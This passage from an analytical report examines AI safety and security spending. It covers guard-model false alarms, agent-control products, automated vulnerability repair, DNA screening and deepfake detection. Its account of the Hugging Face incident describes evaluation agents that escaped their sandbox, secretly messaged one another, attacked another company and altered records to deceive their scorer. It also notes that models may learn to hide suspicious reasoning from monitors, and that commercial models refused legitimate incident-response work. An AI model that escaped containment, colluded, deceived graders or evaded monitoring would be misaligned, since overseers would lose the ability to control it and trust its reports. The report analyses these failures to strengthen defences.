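By the same arithmetic, a guard with a good F1 score can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. If half the items in HaloGuard's benchmarks were harmful, its precision and recall would imply that it wrongly flags about 7.7% of harmless items. On the million requests above, that would mean about 77,000 false alarms and 92 real ones. The true number of false alarms would be lower, because benchmarks deliberately include confusing cases that are rare in ordinary traffic. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* recommends comparing guards by how much harm they catch at a fixed, low false positive rate, and buyers should ask for that figure.

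Long documents make false alarms more likely. HaloGuard splits a long input into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if it finds any window unsafe. If the false positive rate were 0.5% per window and errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless 20-window documents.

An operator whose alarms are 98% false can reasonably block a single reply, because an innocent user loses little, but banning the account on the same evidence would be hard to defend. Operators can look for several alarms from one account, though these may also be false, since a virologist or a security engineer may trigger the filter every day.

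Reviewers also get worse at the job as false alarms pile up. In *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026), a Help Net Security interview about ordinary IT operations, the engineer Mattias Geniar describes teams that get so many alerts that the alerts stop meaning anything. At a hosting company where he was chief technology officer, the whole team met every Monday to go through the past week's alerts and ask whether each had been useful. Teams that review AI alarms could do the same, but it would take even more staff time.

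### Products for agents

A growing market, which venture investors have helped to fund, sells software for controlling agents. The products mostly perform four functions.

An inventory lists the AI agents a company runs, along with each agent's owner, its model, and the tools and data it can access. It covers only agents that somebody registers or that the software discovers, so an assistant that an employee runs from a personal account may never appear.

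Identity products give each agent its own credentials, so that logs show which agent acted and an administrator can cut off one agent without affecting the others. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to also give each running copy of a model its own identifier and keep auditable records of what a user has allowed that copy to do. In late 2025, they judged it too early to say whether these proposals would work at scale.

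Permission controls apply an older security principle, least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task requires. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, argues that AI doesn't change the remedy. It recommends least privilege, credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring for machine accounts that act like "a very fast, very tireless human". A company can do much of this with access-management software it already owns.

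Run-time blocking checks an action just before it takes effect. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions and then either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests of its own tool, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The tests covered only records of misbehaviour, so they did not measure how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work.

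Buyers appear to have almost no independent tests of these products. Elastic, a security software company, published an article matching each stage of the Hugging Face attack to detection rules it already sold, though it did not claim complete coverage. The article appeared after Hugging Face had published the details, and matching rules to a known attack is much easier than noticing one in progress. A fair test would run agents on a mix of ordinary and malicious tasks, then count the harmful actions each product stopped and the legitimate ones it interrupted.

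### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of monitoring

The July break-in tested monitoring at two companies. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. It had switched off its customer safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The agents found a way out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used that service to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

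Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security logs, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. However, OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that OpenAI had received warnings about its agents' behaviour for weeks.

| Date | Warning | Response |
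|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
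| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring exposed the break-in, which had run over a weekend | Hugging Face removed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of the activity, its ability to monitor its agents would be in doubt. According to OpenAI's later account, staff saw parts of the activity and let the evaluations continue,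 which is in some ways worse.

Guardrails then hindered Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack. Its staff had to give a model large amounts of the attackers' real commands, and Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face said the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face said this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before they need one.

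The attack also involved too many actions for people to review by hand. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the path that worked "was hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for METR and the research group Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack. The agents also tried to alter records of their own work to deceive the evaluation's automatic scorer. They succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI reported that none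 of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so they don't address the difference. Their finding gives anyone who relies on transcripts a reason to keep logs where agents can't write to them.

The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the public account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

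OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors specifically to detect the behaviour seen in this incident. Earlier detection might not have been enough anyway, since people investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July but underestimated the problems.

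The most important change may therefore be a rule about how staff respond to alerts. For the most severe ones, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI will sometimes halt harmless experiments as a result. How often depends on its monitors' false positive rate, which it has not published. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

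OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and two independent layers of network isolation. Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. Outside responders, such as the UK's planned National Agentic Security Unit, will still depend on companies to notice and report incidents.

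Reasoning monitors depend on models writing openly about what they are doing, a weakness that more computing won't fix. The monitors did well on the records of this incident partly because the agents wrote openly about cheating. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained using feedback on its written reasoning may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and behave just as badly. Developers who want to keep the monitors useful have to avoid using them to correct the model.

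## AI used to defend against cyberattacks, pathogens and forged media

Guard models can't stop attackers who run their own copies of a model, so governments and companies also pay for AI tools that protect likely targets. These tools repair software, watch for outbreaks, screen DNA orders and try to tell real recordings from fakes. The evidence is strongest for software repair, because people can count the flaws the tools find and fix.

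### How automated repair works

Anthropic's Claude models found a simple flaw in OpenSC, a program for using smart cards. The program copied data into a 32-byte space without checking that it would fit. Longer data spills into neighbouring memory, which can crash the program or, in worse cases, let an attacker take control.

Repairing software starts with scanning it for flaws. Older scanners match code against known bad patterns, or feed a program millions of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. A language model reads the code and looks for assumptions the programmer never checked, such as "this will always be under 32 bytes". Software around the model usually splits a large program into parts and gives each part to a separate agent. Language models can catch flaws that the older methods miss. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had survived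 for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

The model then tries to confirm the flaw by writing a reproducer, an input that should trigger the problem, and running it in a sandbox. For OpenSC, this could be a file with 40 bytes where the program expects at most 32. A crash shows that the bug is real, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could reach it. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a security engineer describes generating reproducers for PHP projects and leaving the projects' maintainers to judge whether each finding was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

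The model then writes a patch. A bad patch for OpenSC might cut the data off at 32 bytes, which would stop the crash but corrupt any longer entry. A better one would reject the input or make more room for it. To test a patch, the software retries the input that triggered the flaw, runs the project's existing tests, and tries other inputs that might trigger the same flaw. These checks can still miss a feature that the patch broke if no test covers it.

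Finally, the maintainers have to accept the patch and release a new version, companies that bundle the program have to update their own products, and whoever runs those products has to test and install the update. A model can help with some of these steps, but it can't make an operator, such as a hospital, restart its servers to apply the update.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and what followed

DARPA tested whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

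Planting flaws lets the organisers count the ones the systems missed, which nobody can do with natural flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to spot, and the contest required only a working patch. It did not test whether busy volunteer maintainers would accept the patches.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, and said that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, which helps explain the quality of the patches and their small number.

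Results since then have been much larger where organisations repair their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through its Claude Security product. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers.

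European agencies have reported good results on a smaller scale. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used several developers' models to review 27 software projects. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (2026), maintainers had assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

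### Where the work piles up

The best public data on the whole process are Anthropic's (2026) running totals from its scans of open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
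| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidate flaws, and maintainers had patched 12% of those they received. People now confirm flaws, decide which ones matter and accept fixes much more slowly than the models find them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and in May it said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

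The totals overstate the delay a little, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic may not notice a fix that a project releases quietly. They also don't measure installation of the fixes, the last step.

Some of the reports aren't worth acting on. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix. Another 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. That is far from the firms' 94.2%, though one project can't represent all 680.

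Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, has checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found 217 entries marked as fixed in November, about 0.6% of all candidates. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Outsiders can't yet verify Anthropic's count of 629 fixes, which may exceed Garrity's partly because the ledger omits many details until a disclosure period ends. But VulnCheck had already found in September that the ledger's entries didn't add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic then claimed.

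Claude also overrates the severity of its findings. As of May, outside reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical. When there are too few reviewers, such errors delay more important work by moving less serious findings to the front of the queue.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

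The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said its security team had known about the problem since at least 2024, before AI helped expose the flaws. The team considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, but progress stalled because nobody saw a practical way to attack. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed it on how the team made decisions and on its lack of resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026).

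In August, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop the missing attack, showing how someone could exploit the flaws, during an audit of PHP that OpenAI had paid for. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) adds that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the flaws some weeks later with help from Google and OpenAI models. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating researchers and security companies while PHP's maintainers prepared the fixes, which AI agents helped test.

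The plan for a quiet release of the fixes failed on 20 October, when details leaked. Calif had accidentally published a video of a working attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The developers brought the release forward by a day, but by then somebody had posted code online that they said exploited the flaws. The US National Security Agency told organisations to update at once or disconnect vulnerable systems. The websites of the French police and the Dutch parliament went offline, as did DigiD, the service Dutch residents use to identify themselves to the government.

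It is less clear whether attackers got in. The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) reported exploit attempts on the day of the release, but the PHP Foundation's director told CNBC that afternoon that she knew of no evidence of working exploits. OpenAI believes AI found the flaws before any attackers did, which is plausible but hard to prove because the problem is at least two years old.

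Many sites stayed offline after the fix existed because their operators were still testing it or waiting for a version that matched their software. Large platforms that could update centrally often had no interruption. Better scanning would have made little difference to the sites that went offline in 2026, because PHP's users needed a faster way to install the fix. In 2024, PHP had needed more people to finish the repair.

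### Daybreak and Glasswing

The two largest developer programmes mainly fund access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others, to let companies use its Mythos Preview model to repair important software before attackers gained access to similar models. On 3 September, OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which offers its cybersecurity models to organisations with small budgets that protect essential services.

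| | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum announced | $1 billion | Up to $104 million |
| Credits and services | The whole sum, as subsidised access, training and support | Up to $100 million in credits |
| Cash | No separate sum | $4 million |
| Who can take part | Utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, at first in the US | About 50 organisations at launch, about 150 more from June |
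| Duration | OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months | No fixed end; became part of a wider programme in October |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes OpenAI's $1 billion as credit for its own products, so a water company can't spend it on staff or new equipment. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promises training and hands-on help, including a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US state and local governments. This support may be worth more to a small utility than the models, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

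The main programme's $1 billion target is ambitious. In December, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business offered up to $25 million in credits for Daybreak models, at $50,000 per organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*. That covers at most 500 organisations. If the main programme also gave $50,000 to each recipient, it would need 20,000 recipients to use up the full amount, ten times the number of organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak by September. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor funding.

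The results OpenAI has promoted come mainly from the wider Daybreak programme, including the European work. When it announced a partnership with NATO in November, it said that the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a month. That figure measures use and does not show whether anything was fixed.

In October, Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had confirmed about 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released more than 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the combined total.

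These figures come from a survey that 33 organisations answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. There are about 200 participants, so assuming that the others found as much as those who replied would give roughly the same multiplier. Organisations with a lot to report are probably more likely to reply, which casts some doubt on that multiplier. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail, that almost nothing had been patched, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws.

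Cash was under 4% of what Anthropic promised. It gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash may be the more useful part, since the main constraint is a shortage of people. If a specialist needs four hours to check one candidate and costs $100 an hour, checking the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed by November would cost about $12.6 million, not including any patches. That is about three times the cash donation. More credits would mainly add to the backlog, unless maintainers also used them to sort reports and draft fixes.

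Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. It also merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security staff access to models with fewer restrictions. The programme has three tiers: defence, simulated attacks by approved organisations, and testing of safety-critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the last tier, which existing Glasswing partners will join.

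### Detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders

Biosurveillance software looks for unusual patterns in two main kinds of data. One is indirect evidence of illness, such as clinic visits, news reports, pharmacy sales and internet searches. The other is genetic material from patients' samples, airport swabs or sewage. AI can read reports in many languages, estimate what a normal week looks like, and sort short fragments of genetic code by whether they come from known or unknown organisms.

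Attempts to detect outbreaks from indirect data have had mixed results. The Canadian company BlueDot flagged unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but ProMED, an email service with human moderators, had sent out a warning the day before. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from searches and did well at first. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that it then overestimated them in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People's searches had changed, and Google's search engine had begun suggesting more health terms. AI systems trained on past behaviour can fail in the same way when behaviour changes.

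Genetic data are more direct, but a new virus may be very rare in the sample. If one in ten million fragments in a city's sewage comes from the virus, and an analyst needs 100 of them to be confident, the laboratory has to read a billion fragments. Better software can recognise the virus from fewer fragments and pick out a sequence unlike any in the database. It does little to reduce the cost of collecting samples every day during years without an outbreak. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants both fund biological defence.

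Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent outbreaks. Companies make DNA from sequences that laboratories send them. Screening software compares each stretch of a sequence with genes from known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews any close match because vaccine researchers have legitimate reasons to order dangerous sequences. The company should also check who the customer is.

AI design tools can defeat screening software that compares genetic sequences with those of known threats, because they can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape stays much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that existing screening software missed many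 of them. After developers made changes, the updated software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

The test was run entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the 3% that went undetected might have been harmless, and some variants rated as unlikely to work might have been dangerous. The result is still encouraging because the developers closed most of the gap within months and before any known misuse.

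Better software for matching DNA orders to dangerous pathogens helps little if suppliers don't screen carefully. In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at MIT, reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus that they ordered. The disguises were simple and needed no AI. Bringing the worst suppliers up to the standard of the best would probably reduce the risk more than further improving the best software.

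### Forged media

Most forgery detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of real and fake images, video or audio. They pick up traces that a generator leaves, such as regular patterns in fine detail, blurred edges around a replaced face, or a voice with no breaths. A new generator leaves different traces, which a detector trained on the old ones may miss. Social media platforms also make forgeries harder to detect by compressing files, which removes much of the fine detail.

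Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that had scored well on older test sets on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of genuine material and forgeries that people had circulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% on video, 48% on audio and 45% on images, so a detector that started close to 1 ended close to guessing.

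Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after further training on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Retraining works only until the next generator appears, so buyers are paying for continuing updates. Wrongly labelling a genuine recording as fake can also do harm, and, as with guard models, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

Provenance marks record where a file came from, so people don't have to guess. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others back, attaches a signed record of which camera or program made a file and what edits followed. Changing the record breaks the signature, but anyone can make a copy without the record by taking a screenshot. Google's SynthID instead makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound, which its software can detect later. These marks are harder to remove, though heavy editing can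 damage them, and someone who runs an open-weight generator can leave them out.

A mark can show that a file came from a particular AI system, but a file without one may still be AI-generated. Marks also help only if viewers see them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real.

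### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that defenders have an advantage starts with their access to code. A software company can scan its own source code before anyone else sees it and deploy a fix to every customer. Once a flaw is fixed, an attacker who found it can no longer use it. AI developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI calls this the "defender's window". If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, good scanners should eventually find them, leaving fewer for attackers.

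Mozilla cleared 271 flaws from one Firefox release using Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Code that one model has cleaned may still contain many flaws that the next can find, so defenders have to keep scanning for as long as models keep improving.

Attackers need only one flaw, and they don't need permission, testing or a maintenance window. They can also study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack whoever hasn't installed it. AI makes this faster, and experts quoted by Hindustan Times said that exploits that used to take weeks or months can now take hours. Defenders also have only a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and two months later Calif worked out the PHP attack with an OpenAI model.

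Much of the disagreement comes down to installation speed, which a simple calculation shows. An organisation is exposed to a published flaw from the day attackers can exploit it until the day it installs the fix:

average number of open flaws = flaws published per day × days exposed to each

Suppose 10 serious flaws a month affect an organisation that takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. The organisation is exposed to each flaw for 10 days, so on average it is exposed to about 3 flaws at a time. If AI doubles the number of published flaws and cuts the attackers' time to one day, the average rises to about 19. If the organisation also starts installing fixes within 3 days, the average falls to 1.3, lower than before AI arrived.

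So the same tools probably help browser makers and large cloud companies, which can update millions of machines in days, and hurt organisations that update slowly. Water utilities, hospitals and small councils often run old systems that they can't easily take offline. Daybreak is right to put such organisations first, but scanning alone could leave them with a longer list of problems and no faster way to fix them. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* describes the UK's planned Cyber Shield and its NERV Centre as using AI to look for critical vulnerabilities in infrastructure. They will face the same difficulty.

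Pathogens are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, even when detection is quick. But an attacker still has to make and spread the pathogen, and each DNA supplier that screens orders properly removes one way of making it. Forged media may favour attackers most, at least for a short time after each new generator appears, because a forger can keep revising a fake until it passes public detectors, and the fake can do its damage before anyone checks it.

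## How the spending is counted, and why the estimates differ

Spending estimates draw on four kinds of record: what suppliers earn, what buyers spend, what investors put into companies, and what governments and foundations budget or grant. Market estimates usually leave out the time of buyers' own staff, although a hospital that wants to install security fixes faster will spend much of the money on it. The estimates differ in what else they omit, so one analyst's figure for a market can be many times another's for the same year.

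### Four ways to count

Analysts can count suppliers' revenue by adding up the sales of companies that sell these tools. This works well for companies that sell nothing else, but larger ones often put an AI feature into a package with a single price, and analysts have to guess how much of the price to assign to that feature. Revenue also excludes free tools, such as AISI's Inspect, and work that organisations do for themselves. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that Britain's national security organisations still do most of their AI assurance in-house. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, gave away one of its own tools, Bailo, which stores AI models and their records, so Bailo does not appear in sales figures either.

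The same transactions can also be counted from buyers' budgets. Gartner (2025), a research company that advises technology buyers, publishes estimates of this "end-user" spending and forecast $213 billion for information security in 2025. Surveys of buyers can also cover staff costs, which sales figures don't include. But buyers don't all classify the same purchase the same way. One company may record a guard model as security and another as cloud computing.

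Data on investors' deals are easy to collect because companies announce them. The Paypers reported that Rein Security, which sells software for controlling AI agents, had raised $25 million, bringing its total to $35 million. The company plans to spend the new money on product development, research and hiring, perhaps over several years. Deal totals leave out companies that fund their growth from sales, and projects inside large companies. They can also include acquisitions, which pay a start-up's shareholders and fund no new work on the tool.

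Public budgets and grants are usually the best documented, provided the analyst keeps pledges, appropriations and disbursements apart. They leave out secret work and the staff a department pays from its general budget. If a department funds an agency that then makes grants, adding the agency's budget to its grants counts the grants twice.

The overlaps between the four records are larger. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 for software that monitors its AI agents. The hospital records $100,000 of spending and the supplier records $100,000 of revenue. A government grant covers $60,000 of the price, and the supplier pays another company $30,000 for the guard model inside the product. Adding the four entries gives $290,000, but the hospital bought only $100,000 of software.

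If a supplier spends $50,000 of its investors' money on engineers in a year, that counts as spending on top of its sales, because sales didn't cover it. An announced funding round doesn't show how much was spent that year, since much of the money may still be in the bank. An analyst could calculate one total by adding suppliers' sales to the investment they spent during the year, but start-ups rarely disclose how much investor money they spend.

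### A twenty-fold gap in AI governance

Estimates vary unusually widely for AI governance software, which companies use to document their AI systems. IMARC Group's *AI Governance Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast* values the worldwide market at $353.1 million in 2025. Global Info Research's *Global AI Governance Tools and Solutions Market 2026* values it at $6,997 million, about 20 times as much. Both companies sell market reports. IMARC Group's page lists the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law, among North American initiatives. The two figures are useful examples of how such numbers arise, but neither is good evidence of the market's size.

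The gap probably comes more from how much of each company's business the analysts count than from which vendors they include. Six companies, including IBM, Google and SAP, appear on both vendor lists. Global Info Research counts data governance, privacy, security and compliance auditing, along with services. IMARC Group appears to count a much narrower set of products, and attributes 66.2% of its total to software and the rest to services.

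Suppose a bank pays a vendor $10 million a year for a data-management system, and $500,000 of that is for a module that tracks the bank's AI models. An analyst could defend counting either the module alone or the whole contract, so two estimates of the same purchase could differ by a factor of 20.

Other published estimates also grow as the definition widens. New Market Pitch's *What is the real market size of the AI governance market?* lists ten of them. Four that focus fairly closely on governance range from $177 million to $258 million for 2024. MarketsandMarkets, which also counts privacy tools and software for running models, gives $890 million for the same year. Two estimates that add security products are between $1.7 billion and $2 billion for 2022 and 2023. The widest, at $51 billion, covers all software for governance, risk and compliance, including software unrelated to AI.

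IMARC Group expects growth of about 35% a year, which is typical of a new product category, while Global Info Research expects 8% for its larger market. The slower rate also suggests that most of the larger market consists of products that companies were buying before they worried about AI. But the two forecasts don't fit together well. If the larger market includes all of IMARC Group's, the rest of it would grow by only about 3% a year until 2032, which is slow for a group of products that includes security and privacy software.

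New Market Pitch, which sells investor presentations, estimates $750 million for 2026. It checks the figure by assuming that AI governance makes up 1% to 2% of the $51 billion market, which gives $510 million to $1.02 billion. The check is weak evidence for the estimate because New Market Pitch gives no source for the 1% to 2%. The agreement among the four low estimates is also weak evidence, because the publishers may rely on similar vendor lists or on one another's reports.

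### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner's figures are more useful, mainly because it publishes a breakdown and regularly revises its forecasts. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on securing AI would reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, 68.7% more than in 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
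| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Application security protects the software that companies build on AI models. Usage control limits which AI services employees use and what data they send to them. A gateway sits between a company's programs and the models they call, and can log and filter the traffic. The largest category is "other", at 48% of the 2026 total, and Gartner's announcement doesn't explain what is in it. The 2026 figures are forecasts, since Gartner published them with four months of the year left.

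Gartner's total excludes security products that use AI to detect or respond to threats, according to Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture*. Gartner counts those products in a separate category, "AI-amplified security". Software Strategies Blog, which analyses Gartner's datasets, reports that Gartner expects $204.5 billion of spending in that category in 2030, compared with $16.4 billion for securing AI. The blog describes the larger figure as existing security budgets moving to products with AI built in, such as firewalls and identity software.

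The two categories add up to an "AI cybersecurity" market of $220.9 billion in 2030, but 93% of that is spending on ordinary security products that now contain AI. As an estimate of spending on protecting AI systems, the total is about 13 times too high.

Gartner's totals also overlap. According to the blog, Gartner began including spending on securing AI in its information security forecast in June 2026. That forecast is $247.5 billion for 2026, so adding the $2.8 billion for securing AI would count it twice. Gartner's figure for all AI spending, $2.67 trillion in 2026, counts a chip both on its own and as part of the server that contains it, so it is a poor measure of what buyers spend.

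Even two of Gartner's estimates may be inconsistent. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million. The August table has $275 million for AI governance platforms that year, 44% less. The February figure may include services, or governance features in other products. If both figures cover the same thing, Gartner cut its estimate within six months, and its August announcement didn't mention the change.

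Vendors quote these forecasts when they raise money. The Paypers' article on Rein Security cites Gartner's $4.8 billion figure as background to the deal. A forecast of fast growth can attract investment, which other analysts may then count as evidence of growth.

### The UK's study of AI assurance

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employ 12,572 people and generate £1.01 billion. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis, which DSIT published as a separate annex.

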